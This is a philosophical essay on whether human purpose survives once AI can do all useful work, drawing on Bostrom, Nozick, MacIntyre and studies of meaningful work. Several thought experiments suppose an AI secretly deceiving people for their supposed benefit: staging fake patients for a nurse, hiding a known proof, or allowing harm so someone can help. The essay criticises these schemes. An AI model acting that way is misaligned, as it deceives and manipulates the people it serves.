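Bostrom's name for what Striver and Seeker have is *artificial purpose*, a goal that someone adopts or sets up for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. As Hammerton describes the idea, an AI could design challenges that draw fully on people's abilities, which by then might be much greater than they are now. There is already a large market for less ambitious versions. People spent more than $109 billion on video games in 2017, according to Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*

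Striver knows that nobody needs his house, yet he presumably gets frustrated when a joint doesn't fit. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an explanation of how people can care about such goals in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In what he calls achievement play, players want to win because winning is worth something to them. In striving play, a player takes up the goal of winning because she values the struggle to win. She has to want to win while the game lasts, or there is no struggle, but afterwards she can drop the goal without losing anything important.

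In one of his arguments that people really do this, a man and his wife are evenly matched at a board game, and the husband finds a strategy guide that would let him beat her every time. If he only wanted to win, he would read it. He doesn't, because it would spoil the game, but he still does everything he can to beat her that evening. Party games like Twister are another example, since falling over is fun only for people who are trying to stay up.

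Striving play suits the number theorist rather well, but it suits the nurse much less. The number theorist can take up a problem because it will make her think hard, want the proof badly for three years, and lose interest soon after she has it, without harming anyone. A nurse who wants her patient to recover only so that she can have the struggle, and who stops caring when her shift ends, is not kind, however hard she tries while she is there. Kindness requires her to care about his recovery for his sake, and she can't take up and drop that concern as she could an interest in winning at Twister.

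On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander questions whether even sport could survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly what she would lift in two years, and was never wrong, he doubts that the contest would be worth watching. The forecast would spoil the suspense, but the lifter would still have to lift the weight, and if she wanted the effort, she could train without the forecast.

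### The sadness pledge

Games don't help people who want to make a difference to someone else. Alexander describes Bostrom's answer for these people, which Alexander finds a little gimmicky. Person A pledges to be sad unless Person B climbs Everest. If willpower isn't enough to make A sad, he can have his brain altered. B now has to reach the summit to save A from sadness. A agrees to this because he is also helping B, by giving B a purpose.

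Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sadness would be worth −10 to A and that B has a 70% chance of reaching the top.

| | A's happiness, compared with making no pledge |
|---|---|
| A pledges and B reaches the top | 0 |
| A pledges and B fails | −10 |
| Average over both outcomes | −3 |

Once A has made the pledge, B's success is worth 10 to him. But the climb can never leave him less sad than if he had kept quiet. So only what the pledge does for B, or what A gets from making it for her, can justify it.

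B's climb does seem to be real benevolence. She is on a freezing ridge because another person will be miserable if she turns back, and he will be just as miserable even though he brought it on himself. Likewise, a paramedic is still helping a man who shot himself in the foot when she treats his wound.

The difficulty comes earlier, when A tells B his plan. If B cares about him, she will ask him not to go through with it, and if he agrees, she has nobody to save. She gets her purpose only if he insists, or if she lets him risk his happiness because she wants a purpose. Letting him do so isn't necessarily callous, since people often accept presents that involve some sacrifice by the giver. But then her concern for A can't be her reason for welcoming the pledge.

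A's side of the bargain is less strange. Nobody arranged B's lack of purpose, so if the pledge gives her a purpose, A has met a need that already existed, and he may be the more straightforward benefactor of the two. But he succeeds only if saving him from a sadness he chose is worth something to B. If she finds the whole thing silly, he has risked being sad for nothing. A's help therefore depends on the value of B's help, which the pledge can't supply.

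This is clearer with an easier task. Two neighbours could each pledge to be miserable unless the other stands on one leg for an hour. If both manage it, each has saved the other from misery, but they end the hour just as they began it, except for sore legs. Climbing Everest is a better choice because it is hard and beautiful, but it has those qualities without any pledge.

The self-defeat argument applies only in part to the pledge, in which A creates a need so that B can meet it. If need is only a condition for help to be good, the goodness of B's help gives A no reason to create the need. But when an AI allows a stroke so that a nurse can be useful, the patient is harmed to give the nurse a purpose. In the pledge, A bears the burden himself, and he agreed to it. The pledge therefore avoids the worst thing about preserving strokes, which was that someone was sacrificed or cheated. A's consent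 doesn't show that the arrangement achieves anything, though, because two adults can freely agree to something pointless.

Someone who consents to such an arrangement may also change his mind. Alexander discusses Bostrom's suggestion of utopia-free zones, where no machine will rescue a climber who falls. He asks what should happen when someone lying in a crevasse shouts that he regrets his choice, and whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. A may likewise want to cancel the pledge if B has twisted her ankle at base camp and he has been miserable for three weeks. If he can cancel it, his happiness never really depended on her, and she was playing a game in which his happiness was the score. If he can't, someone has to refuse relief to a man who is begging for it. B went up the mountain for his sake, so she should be the first to argue for giving him that relief.

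B needs to have agreed as well. "I'll be miserable unless you climb Everest" is normally emotional blackmail.

Alexander mentions a more natural version of the pledge, which is playing in a competition that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup. The fans will be sad if their team loses, but they didn't decide to be sad in order to give the players a purpose.

Sponsored runs are perhaps the closest existing practice to the pledge. A friend promises £50 to a hospice if B finishes a marathon. The hospice's need is real, and only its connection with running is arranged, since the friend could simply send the money. If B collapses at mile 22, most sponsors pay anyway, so they are willing to let a good result depend on her only until it looks as if somebody might go without.

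### When nobody tells the helper

Striver, Seeker, A and B all know what they are doing. An AI could also arrange a task in secret. Suppose that after it has ended strokes, it fills the nurse's ward with machines that look and behave exactly like stroke patients but feel nothing. At four in the morning she notices that a man's face has begun to droop, gets him treated in time, and goes home exhausted and happy. Suits would not call this a game, because a player has to accept the rules knowingly and she thinks she is at work.

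The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a purer case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His *experience machine* stimulates the brain to give people any experience they like. Someone connected to it may be convinced that she is curing cancer when she is floating in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect for life, partly because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. The nurse's ward has real beds and a real floor, but it is like the experience machine in the respect that matters to her, because she feels that she has helped when nobody has been helped.

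Nozick also imagined a *result machine*, which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. A post-instrumental AI is close to a result machine, and Yorke discusses Suits's Utopia in these terms. The AI in the nurse's case has acted as both an experience machine and a result machine. It has ended strokes, so everyone who would have been her patient is well, and it has given her the satisfaction of looking after them, but her satisfaction has no connection to their being well.

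People's reluctance to use the experience machine is imperfect evidence that they value this connection. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, nearly half said they would stay, so some of the usual reluctance may be attachment to the life one has. But the nurse is attached to her patients, and if she learned the truth, wanting to keep her job would do little to help her accept that the man with the drooping face had never existed.

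Someone could also agree in advance to be deceived. Alexander imagines a bored Utopian who enters a simulation, with little or no memory of her earlier life, and grows up as Napoleon. She might instead choose to nurse wounded soldiers at Scutari in 1854. This would not wrong her, since she chose to be deceived. But if the simulated soldiers could suffer, someone would have created wounded men so that she could help them, and the argument about preserving need would apply here too.

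If the patients couldn't suffer, the nurse would wake up having saved no one, but she would have learned how she behaves when she believes men are dying. Alexander makes a similar point about a simulation of nineteenth-century America. Someone who woke from it and learned that he had owned slaves there without questioning it would be ashamed, although he had harmed nobody. So being ready to help falls somewhere between feeling that one has helped and having helped. The nurse on the false ward really was attentive and kind, and she can take credit for that, though she would probably say that the whole point was to be kind to somebody.

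Secretly arranging troubles would also spoil the help that people can still give. Even when machines are very capable, a man whose wife has left him may still want his brother to come and sit with him. If everyone knew that the AI sometimes arranged troubles so that people could feel useful, the brother would have to wonder whether it had arranged this one. Perfect secrecy would prevent this suspicion, but people could then never find out which parts of their lives were real.

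### What staging leaves of a discovery

Suppose the AI deceives the number theorist in the same way. It has already proved a conjecture but lets her believe the problem is open, and after four years she finds a proof. She is wrong to think she was first, and the AI has treated her badly, but she really does understand why the theorem is true.

Hurka thinks that people on the experience machine lack a connection to reality. That connection can be knowledge, where a person's beliefs fit the world, or achievement, where she makes the world fit her aims. He scores both with a simple system, which he admits is artificial. Each thing a person knows counts for one unit, plus one more for every other thing it helps to explain. Seven unrelated facts are worth 7. If instead one principle explains two others, and each of those explains two particular facts, the top principle is worth 7, the two below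 it 3 each, and the four facts 1 each, for a total of 17.

A proof whose parts all fit together in this way is worth 17 to the number theorist even if the AI found it first, because the score depends only on what she understands and whether it is true.

Achievements score in the same way, with means and ends in place of explanations, but a goal counts only if the person reaches it. Suppose the nurse also has seven goals, with saving the patient's life at the top and smaller ones, such as spotting the droop and reading the scan, below it. With no patient, she can't reach the top goal, so she loses its 7 units and keeps 10. That is probably still too generous, because she gets more than half the full score for a night on which she helped nobody, and most nurses would say that the smaller goals mattered only because of the patient. Hurka would take off more, since he thinks that saving a life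 has extra value because the result is good.

An AI can arrange a discovery by hiding what it knows, without changing the theorem. Arranging a rescue, however, interferes with what the rescuer cares about. Either nobody is in danger and she rescues no one, or somebody is in danger because the AI put him there.

A staged discovery keeps its value only if the AI leaves the evidence alone, though. In 1725 Johann Beringer, a professor at Würzburg, began to collect stones from a nearby hill. They were shaped like lizards, frogs and spiders in their webs, and some had the name of God on them in Hebrew letters. He published a book about them the next year, but two of his colleagues had arranged for someone to carve the stones and plant them for him to find. Beringer learned nothing about fossils from the stones because the evidence was fake. A mathematician can protect herself to some extent by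 checking her proof line by line, but a biologist would have to trust the AI that runs her laboratory not to falsify the evidence.

An AI has little reason to stage discoveries secretly, since Seeker gains as much understanding from his experiments when he knows that the computers have the answers. He gives up only the belief that he is first, which would have been false. A staged rescue loses much more when the rescuer knows it is staged. Nurses practise resuscitation on plastic dummies, and medical students learn to break bad news to actors. They can do it well or badly and be proud of doing it well, but they know that the exercise itself did not help a patient.

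If the AI eventually confessed to the number theorist, she might never forgive it, but she could still lecture on her theorem the next morning. The nurse might want to know how the man with the drooping face was doing, but there would be no such man.

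## The view that local and cultural meaning remains

Few patients on a stroke ward mind which nurse answers the bell, but most mind whether their own daughter visits on Sunday. A machine that nursed better than any human could take over the nurses' work but not the daughter's visit, because her father wants to see her in particular.

One reply to the pessimist is that it may still matter to particular people who does a particular thing. This could be true even if an AI could always produce as much welfare and knowledge in some other way, so that no human act changed how much of either there is in the world. If a daughter didn't make a planned visit to her father, an AI could perhaps cheer him up just as well with a film and good conversation, but he would have spent the afternoon without her. Her visit has *local meaning*, which is the value an activity has because a particular family, community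 or tradition cares that its own members do it.

The ward needed the nurse because nobody else available did the job better, so she was needed less as the machines improved. The father needs his daughter because he wants her in particular, and better machines can't change that. Competition from machines therefore can't destroy this local meaning, though it would be lost if he stopped caring who comes.

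### Bostrom on sociocultural entanglement

According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom offers five "rings of defence" against futility in *Deep Utopia*. The first four are pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and artificial purposes, all of which people could still have in a post-instrumental world. The fifth is *sociocultural entanglement*, the purposes that come from people's ties to one another and to shared customs. Cuthbertson's examples are caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand to express a particular feeling. An AI also can't do better than a child's drawing for her parents, because they weren't looking for the best drawing.

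Bostrom explained to Clearer Thinking how such ties produce a purpose that nobody made up. With two people, A and B, the explanation goes like this:

1. A cares about B, and so wants B to have what B wants.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing himself.
3. If A gets an AI to do it, B doesn't have what B wants.
4. So A has a reason to do it himself, however good the AI is.

Whether an AI can replace A depends on exactly what B wants. If B wants soup, an AI can bring it, but if B wants A to make the soup, only A can do that. Spencer Greenberg, interviewing Bostrom, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI could write a very good one, but the couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had put no thought into it.

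Bostrom admitted that the two-person version was "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common, especially in traditions. If people built robots to perform a ritual, they would not have continued the tradition. He also expects people to discover what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars that nobody can see until the sun sets, where the sun stands for everything urgent today, including injustice, pain and the rent.

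The second step works only if B wants the thing anyway. Arena Magazine mentions Bostrom's idea of a "gift of purpose" from a friend who requires you personally to do something. If the friend adopted the requirement only to give you something to do, the gift is a milder form of the sadness pledge and has the same problems.

### Relationships, traditions and membership

In the simplest cases, a relationship makes someone irreplaceable. A woman whose husband has died may want to talk to the friend who was at their wedding. An AI could know every fact about the wedding, but it wasn't there, and it can't become a friend of thirty years in time to help her.

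Traditions work differently, because the person who cares may be dead. Astral Codex Ten gives religious and family examples: nobody can build a robot to go to church for them on Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur, and a hard-working grandmother may have wanted her own descendants to remember her. A living father can tell his daughter not to visit this week, but the dead grandmother can't release her family from her wish. She also can't complain if they forget it, so they could easily let it lapse.

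The remaining kind of meaning comes from membership in a community. Every 15 May, the people of Gubbio in central Italy run up a mountain carrying three wooden structures, each weighing roughly 300 kilograms and topped with the statue of a saint. A lorry could take all three up in a few minutes, but the people want their own sons and neighbours to carry them. A team of stronger men from Milan would serve that purpose little better than the lorry.

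Discovery can also be local in this way. Suppose the number theorist and four colleagues meet every Thursday to work out a proof that an AI has already published but none of them has read. When one of them finds the missing lemma, she isn't the first to know it, but she has discovered something that nobody in the group knew. The other four, who have been stuck on it since March, are delighted.

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described what such a circle offers in *After Virtue* (1981). He uses *practice* to mean a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but bricklaying and noughts and crosses are not. Each practice has *internal goods*, which people can get only by taking part and trying to meet its standards. Money and fame are external goods, since people can always get them in other ways.

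MacIntyre imagines paying a clever child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat. If she comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination particular to chess, cheating will get her nothing she wants. Letting an AI choose her moves would be cheating. An AI can supply the external goods of any practice, but the members of the Thursday circle can get the internal goods of mathematics only by doing it themselves.

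MacIntyre's account doesn't show that any particular person is irreplaceable, since chess would continue without the child. The account also helps the mathematician more than the nurse. Nursing is a practice, and its internal goods include the trained ability to notice a drooping face. But its standards are about patients getting better, so nurses would have nothing to be good at if there were no patients.

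Lederman adds a case that involves only one person. He thinks no machine can take over the job of becoming oneself, with one's own kind of patience, humour and rage. If a woman asks an AI to edit her brain so that she is never impatient, she will be patient, but she won't have made herself patient.

### Where a custom shades into an arranged task

An arranged task exists so that someone will have something to do. The daughter's visit and the race in Gubbio happen for other reasons. A rough test is whether the people who want the thing done would still want it if the person doing it were already busy. The father would still want his daughter to come if she had a demanding job, and might want it more. In the sadness pledge, however, the man would have no reason to make himself sad if his friend already had plenty to live for.

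In many cases, people value an activity partly for itself and partly because it gives someone something to do. A grandmother may ask her grandson to tend her grave every Sunday both because she loves the idea and because she thinks he needs to get out of the house. A village council might invent a festival because young people have nothing to do, and the young people might come to love it.

Something like this happened with Manchester City, which began in 1880 as a church football team in West Gorton, a poor district where, by most accounts, the parish wanted to keep young men away from drink and gang fights. The matches were therefore close to arranged tasks. Nearly a century and a half later, people weep when the team loses, and their attachment to it doesn't depend on that original purpose.

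A custom can therefore come to matter for reasons other than the one it was started for. This makes the line between local meaning and artificial purpose less sharp than Bostrom implies by putting them in separate rings. Even a task set up by an AI might become a real tradition after two or three generations, if people came to care about it and knew how it had begun. But an AI can't create a tradition that people already have reason to care about, only start a practice that they may come to care about later.

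### Whether a robot would be the better parent

Parents seem to be the clearest example of irreplaceable people, but Bostrom's example of an artificial nanny casts doubt on this. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom writes that parents might be slightly harming their children whenever they "indulged in some DIY parenting".

To apply Lederman's point about small needs, a parent can compare how much worse than a robot she would do a task with how much it matters to her child that she does it. The comparison favours the parent for making soup. But if the child has meningitis, an hour's delay in recognising the illness could kill her, and the parent's tenderness would not make up for that, so the robot should watch for meningitis.

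Small harms also add up. A father who puts his daughter to bed every night until she is twelve does it more than 4,000 times. If he snaps at her one night in fifty, the robot would have been kinder on nearly ninety nights. But he could leave the robot in charge when he is exhausted, and his daughter would still have a father who puts her to bed.

Bostrom also told the podcaster Johnathan Bi in an interview that even a robot that did everything better than a child's parent would not continue the relationship the child already has. He thinks this might matter even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the change, because a different person would be in the role, and people who care about truth in relationships might count that as bad in itself.

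Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to replace a seven-year-old's mother, but a much weaker reason for a mother to bring up a newborn herself, because she and the baby have hardly any relationship to continue. If a robot brought the baby up, the child would probably become attached to the robot, and seven years later the same argument would favour keeping the robot. A parent who wants to be irreplaceable therefore has to do much of the parenting early on, when the child has the least reason to care who does it.

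Many parents would answer that they want to bring up their own child and don't need a reason, and that a slightly worse upbringing by someone who loves her isn't an injury. People already disagree about a modest version of this. Rodriguez and Wiblin, who present a podcast together, discussed Wiblin's informal poll about hiring a "supernanny" whose company a child would find more enriching and enjoyable than the parent's. About half thought this was good parenting and half thought it was bad. The poll included only people he happened to ask, but it suggests that neither side can treat its view as common sense.

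### Zones without AI help

Parents and festivals don't offer much danger, but people who want some could go to Bostrom's utopia-free zones. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the passing references to these zones were the only sentences in Bostrom's book he appreciated without reservation. He wonders whether utopians would have their own Amish, in a version of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where people did heavy farm work and went hungry if the corn failed.

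Danger in such a zone can escape the self-defeat argument, because a climber wants to get up a mountain that could kill her, not to make it safe. Climbing a safe mountain would be a different activity. She also isn't asking anyone else to bear the danger so that she can have a purpose.

Zones also allow serious benevolence. Suppose two people are climbing on the same rope, with no AI standing by, and one falls. His partner saves his life by holding him. Unlike the man in the sadness pledge, the fallen climber had his own reasons for taking the risk, and his partner can wish he were safe and still respect his decision to come. If she had talked him into it because she wanted to rescue someone, the self-defeat argument would fully apply to her.

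Some of the zones Alexander imagines make it hard to decide who may enter, even if any adult who understands the risk could go. A man who regrets learning whether God exists might enter one where the machines erase the knowledge and reduce his intelligence so that he can't work it out again. He can consent before entering, but afterwards he won't know what he gave up, so he can't reconsider. Someone outside would have to reconsider for him, or he would have to set a date in advance for getting his memory back.

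It is also unclear whether the climber could refuse rescue in advance. English law lets adults refuse a medical treatment in advance, but the refusal takes effect only when they can no longer decide for themselves, and they can withdraw it until then. By that standard, a climber shouting for help from a crevasse has withdrawn his refusal, and anyone who can save him should.

He may object that a mountain with rescue on request isn't the one he wanted. Distance might be a better way to give him what he wants. If the nearest machine is three days away, nobody has to stand by while he begs for help. Sailors accept roughly this when they cross the Southern Ocean beyond helicopter range. Someone still has to decide to keep the machines that far away, but that person is making a rule for a place rather than refusing a particular man. The difference is real, though it may not matter much to his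 mother.

Children born in a zone have not agreed to its terms. In a 1944 case about a girl selling religious magazines, the United States Supreme Court said that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves but not to make martyrs of their children. The same principle would let a couple risk starvation on their farm but would not let them starve their son. He should get outside food if the corn fails and outside medicine if he has appendicitis. The farm then becomes less like the one his parents wanted, because whether he eats no longer depends on their harvest.

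He also needs a real chance to leave. In 1972 the same court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. If a boy turns eighteen without ever having heard of the world outside the zone, or without having learned anything he could use there, he can't be said to have chosen to stay.

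Alexander points out that arguing about such rules could give people something worthwhile to do. However rich people became, they would still have to settle whether to allow a zone without a safe word. An AI could advise them and predict the results, but if the rule is supposed to rest on their agreement, they have to agree to it themselves.

### Sport and religion once everything is understood

Alexander doubts that sport and religion, two of the most likely sources of local meaning, would survive a complete understanding of how they work. Besides the problem of forecasts, he argues that if athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win. If they had engineered genes, nobody could say which advantages were unfair, and most of what counted as talent would be skill at exploiting the definitions of unfairness. He thinks keeping contests fair would require something like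 a surveillance state.

This is a serious problem for the Olympics but a much smaller one for Gubbio. In Gubbio's race, the three saints finish in the same order every year, with Ubaldo, the town's patron, first. Everyone in the crowd knows the result and comes to see whether the men they know will run well and keep the saint upright. Parents at a school sports day also usually have a good idea who will win, and they still watch their own child come fifth with great interest. Sport may well lose its point for people who follow it to find out who is best, but this is less likely for people who follow it because of who is taking part.

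Religion is harder to defend. If superintelligent people worked out that no religion was true, Alexander says, they would have nothing to worship. If one religion turned out to be true in every detail, he thinks going to church would be like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people could pray if they lacked nothing, or atone if they could remove their sinfulness.

Some of this reasoning is hasty. Many believers have felt certain of God without treating prayer as an administrative duty, and people who lack nothing can still give thanks. Someone who had her bad temper removed would still owe an apology to everyone she had shouted at. Jews who don't believe in God sometimes fast on Yom Kippur because their grandparents did, and a proof of atheism wouldn't take away that reason. But a person whose faith consists in trusting God without knowing would lose that faith if God's existence were proved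 or disproved. Keeping the ritual for her grandparents' sake might then feel to her like mourning her religion.

### When help is one request away

Local meaning often depends on turning down help, which is hard to keep doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five people in the Thursday circle has a 1% chance of looking at the AI's proof in any given week. The chance that nobody looks for a whole year is 0.99^260, or about 7%. If each person's weekly chance is 0.1%, it is about 77%. A small difference in self-control makes a large difference to the group, though someone who has looked can keep quiet, as people do about the endings of detective stories.

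The Amish show that a group can do much better than this. Their numbers in North America have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, although cars and televisions have been available nearby for most of that time. Every church district has rules that its members review together, so they don't rely on each person's willpower. Many districts allow a shared telephone in a shed at the end of a lane but not one in the kitchen. They are mostly protecting their dependence on one another, so they will still take a sick child to a modern hospital.

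Jewish law similarly combines abstaining with rescue. Observant Jews don't drive on the Sabbath, but the law requires them to drive if that is needed to save a life. This exception has not made the Sabbath pointless, because the Sabbath was never meant to keep sick people from getting care.

Amish people who break with the church after baptism may find that their relatives will no longer eat at the same table with them. Some members may stay for that reason. If so, the community's shared life has less of the value that its defenders claim for it. A group that lets people leave freely will treat its members better but may not last as long.

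People may also come to prefer the machines, a danger no rule can deal with. Greenberg told Bostrom on Clearer Thinking that a friend of his still preferred talking to him about her problems, but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. Bostrom wondered whether disapproval of artificial companions was partly a matter of age, and whether people who grew up with them would think everyone else had hang-ups. If the father on the stroke ward comes to like his machine's company as much as his daughter's, she loses her special place in his life, though nobody has done anything to her that she could reasonably forbid.

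### Whether local meaning is enough

Even if local meaning lasts, it may not replace what the nurse loses. She mattered to her patients because they were ill and she was there to turn them at four in the morning, though none of them cared that it was she who did it. Being somebody's sister is a different way of mattering. She was also a sister before the machines came, so that kind of meaning can't make up for the loss unless she now has more of it.

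Local and cultural meaning might even increase if AI took over work such as nursing. A nurse on night shifts misses school plays and falls asleep at her brother's birthday. With her nights free, she could be a much better sister. Bostrom compares subtler values to stars, which we can see only when the sun is down. This suggests that she would also notice reasons for acting that she is now too busy to see. But stars don't get brighter when the sun goes down. If the subtler values were always there and always mattered as much, she would appreciate them more, but the more pressing ones, such as patients needing her care, would still be missing.

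Alexander replies that most people aren't revolutionising society or pursuing a great mission now. They are "just sort of getting by", and could go on doing that in utopia. One person who read Lederman's essay seemed to think him a bit of an alien for not realising that caring relationships were the only real source of meaning. Lederman says that he feels part of the great human projects, including the advancement of knowledge, even though his own work is in a backwater, but that he couldn't feel part of projects he was unable to understand. He also says that he wouldn't know how to be proud of a life devoted to family, friends, art and games, because his parents brought him up to contribute to society. For someone like him, local meaning would be a consolation for losing those projects.

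This view offers little to people without family or close friends, because local meaning depends on others already caring about you. A man with no one can now work in a hospital, where strangers will need him every day whether or not they like him. An AI that took his job could introduce him to people and find him a choir, but it couldn't make the choir miss him when he stayed at home. Defenders of local meaning can answer only that people might take more trouble over one another if they had more time.

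### The chestnut words

While staying with his wife's parents in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps, Lederman looked for something that resembled his grief. People there once depended so heavily on chestnuts that one village gave the name Bread Street to a street lined with chestnut trees. A porridge of chestnut flour is *skelt* in Sellero, *pult* in Paspardo and *migole* in Malonno, a few villages away. Boiled chestnuts are *tetighe*. Every hundred yards of the path to the cabins where the cows spent the summer has its own name.

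The young people don't speak the dialects any more. They drive up to the cabins, too fast to need names for the places on the way, and some of them buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this. But the young don't wish more people had to stay and speak the dialect, and the old don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

So a loss can deserve grief even if no one was wrong to let it happen. The chestnut words mattered partly because people were hungry, and it would have been cruel to keep families hungry to save the words.

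Not every loss of local culture is excusable. In some nineteenth-century Welsh schools, teachers hung a piece of wood round the neck of a child they caught speaking Welsh, and often beat whichever child was wearing it at the end of the day. They had no right to do that, even if English was useful to the children later. If people in a post-instrumental world give up their festivals because they would rather do something else, their grandparents can be sad about it. The grandparents have grounds for complaint if the AI runs everything so that nobody can refuse its help.

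Val Camonica also gives defenders of local meaning a reason to worry. Women in Sellero used to gossip while they did their laundry at the public fountains, and families picnicked when they brought in the hay. Lederman says that people there now miss the gossip and the picnics. Both are still allowed, and the fountains would still be a pleasant place to talk. But people went there to wash clothes, and they mostly stayed at home once they had washing machines.

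Unlike the work of a stroke ward, a dialect can continue without the hardship that produced it. A grandmother in Sellero can teach a child to say *skelt* over a bowl of food made with shop-bought flour, and teach him the names along the path if he is willing to walk up it with her.

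## The points of disagreement and the evidence on them

Real cases, such as the end of the gossip at Sellero's fountains, should carry some weight in this debate, which philosophers have conducted largely through imagined examples of nurses and mathematicians. Psychologists and economists have studied people whose help made no difference or whose work came to nothing. Go players have lived with unbeatable machines for a decade, and in 2026 many mathematicians began to wonder whether machines would soon outdo them too.

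### Needed, or only wanted

Danaher's severance problem implies that people have to make a difference, and Lederman comes close to agreeing. He defines service as work that meets other people's "significant needs and wants", so the people served don't have to be in danger, but something that matters to them has to depend on the work. Bostrom requires much less, since for him it is enough that a couple want their friend to write his own wedding speech.

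In *Making a Difference Matters* (2013), the psychologist Lara Aknin and colleagues studied when giving makes the giver happy. They invited about 120 students to donate to a children's charity, either UNICEF, which spends donations on many things, or Spread the Net, which promised a mosquito net for every ten dollars. Students who gave more were happier afterwards if they had heard about the nets, but the size of the gift made no difference among those who had heard about UNICEF. If cheerful students simply gave more, the same pattern should have appeared for both charities. In a second experiment, people remembered spending money on themselves or on someone else, and the happiest were those who remembered a gift that had done some good.

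In 2020 Aknin and another team repeated the main experiments on generous spending, using larger samples and a plan they had registered in advance. They had 712 students buy something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier. The researchers found no difference in happiness when 1,950 adults only recalled such spending, but they found a small difference when 5,199 adults did a more engaging version of the recall task. None of the three experiments tested whether givers have to see the effect of their gift, so that finding still rests on the 2013 paper.

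Children need mosquito nets, so the paper can't show whether being wanted would have been enough. Another of Aknin's experiments comes closer to testing this. She and her colleagues handed out ten-dollar Starbucks gift cards, and the happiest people were those who used the card to buy someone else a coffee and stayed to drink it with them. People who gave the card away were less happy. Nobody needs a Starbucks coffee, so people can evidently enjoy being useful in a trivial way if they have company.

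All these experiments measured happiness, usually within a few hours. A nurse may finish a night shift miserable and still think her work is the most worthwhile thing she does. Roy Baumeister and colleagues surveyed 397 American adults for a 2013 paper and found that people who saw themselves as givers tended to be less happy but to find their lives more meaningful. People who worried a lot showed the same pattern. The happiness people get from a coffee with a friend may therefore be a poor guide to what the nurse would lose if an AI did her work.

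A better experiment would separate being needed from being asked for. Researchers could tell half of a hospital's volunteers, truthfully, that someone else would have done the job if they hadn't come. They could also arrange for half the patients to ask for a particular volunteer by name. Bostrom's view would look much stronger if, after six months, volunteers who were asked for but not needed found the work as meaningful as those needed by patients who hadn't asked for them. Danaher could still object that people can be wrong about what gives their lives meaning, as he thinks a contented Sisyphus would be.

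### Knowing that the result is redundant

Economists have tried something like the first half of that experiment. In 2008 Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman gave each participant ten dollars and let them donate any of it to a charity they chose. The experimenters explained beforehand that the charity would receive the same total whatever the participant gave, because they would reduce their own contribution by a dollar for each dollar donated. About 57% of the participants still gave something, and the average gift was a fifth of the money.

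Crumpler and Grossman's participants gave to charity even though their gifts didn't change how much it received, which suggests that people like giving even when it achieves nothing. But Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos pointed out in 2014 that the gifts saved the experimenters money, so participants were in effect giving to them. When Tonin and Vlassopoulos asked people to give directly to the experimenter, with no charity involved, people gave about as much. Some of Crumpler and Grossman's donors may just have felt awkward about keeping all ten dollars.

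Suits and Nguyen would say that redundancy needn't spoil a task, because people can take up a goal for the sake of the struggle. The best-known evidence against them is *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec. They paid 40 male students to build Lego figures, $2 for the first and 11 cents less for each one after, until the student chose to stop. Half the students had their finished figures left on the desk, while for the other half the experimenter took each figure apart as the student built the next one, then gave him the same pieces to build with again. In another experiment, roughly a hundred students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*, also for falling pay.

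| Task | What the experimenter did with finished work | Average number finished |
|---|---|---|
| Lego figures | Left them on the desk | 10.6 |
| Lego figures | Took them apart in front of the builder | 7.2 |
| Letter sheets | Looked each one over and filed it | 9.0 |
| Letter sheets | Put each one on a pile without looking | 6.8 |
| Letter sheets | Shredded each one at once | 6.3 |

On these averages, students whose figures stayed on the desk stopped when the next one would have paid about 83 cents, while those who saw theirs taken apart stopped at about $1.21, so the second group in effect wanted 38 cents more to continue.

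But both groups of builders knew that the experimenter would take every figure apart before the next student came. Their work was equally useless, so its uselessness can't explain the difference. With the letter sheets, ignoring a sheet discouraged people almost as much as shredding it, and they did much more work when somebody glanced at it and put it in a folder. They seem to have wanted someone to notice the work, whether or not anyone had a use for it. A number theorist whose four colleagues are waiting to see her lemma has people who will notice her work, even if the AI proved the lemma years ago.

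Ariely said in a 2012 talk that students who loved Lego built more figures than the others when the figures stayed on the desk, but that their love of Lego made no difference when he took them apart. If enjoying an activity were enough protection, as Nguyen's account might suggest, the Lego lovers should have built more in both cases.

Ariely's Lego study had only forty students. A journal also retracted a different paper of his in 2021 because it contained fabricated data. He denies fabricating the data, and that paper was unrelated to the Lego study, but the retraction makes independent evidence more important. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner provided some in 2013, when they paid about 2,500 online workers to label medical images. Workers who were told that they were marking tumour cells for cancer researchers were more likely to take the job, and labelled more images, than workers who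 were told nothing about its purpose. Workers who were told that their labels would be thrown away labelled as many images as those who were told nothing, but less carefully.

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did one office task, such as drafting a social media post or thinking up ideas, either with ChatGPT's help or alone, then did a different task alone. Those who started with ChatGPT did better work on the first task but not on the second. According to the researchers' summary, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20% when they went back to working alone, while people who had worked alone throughout changed little on either measure.

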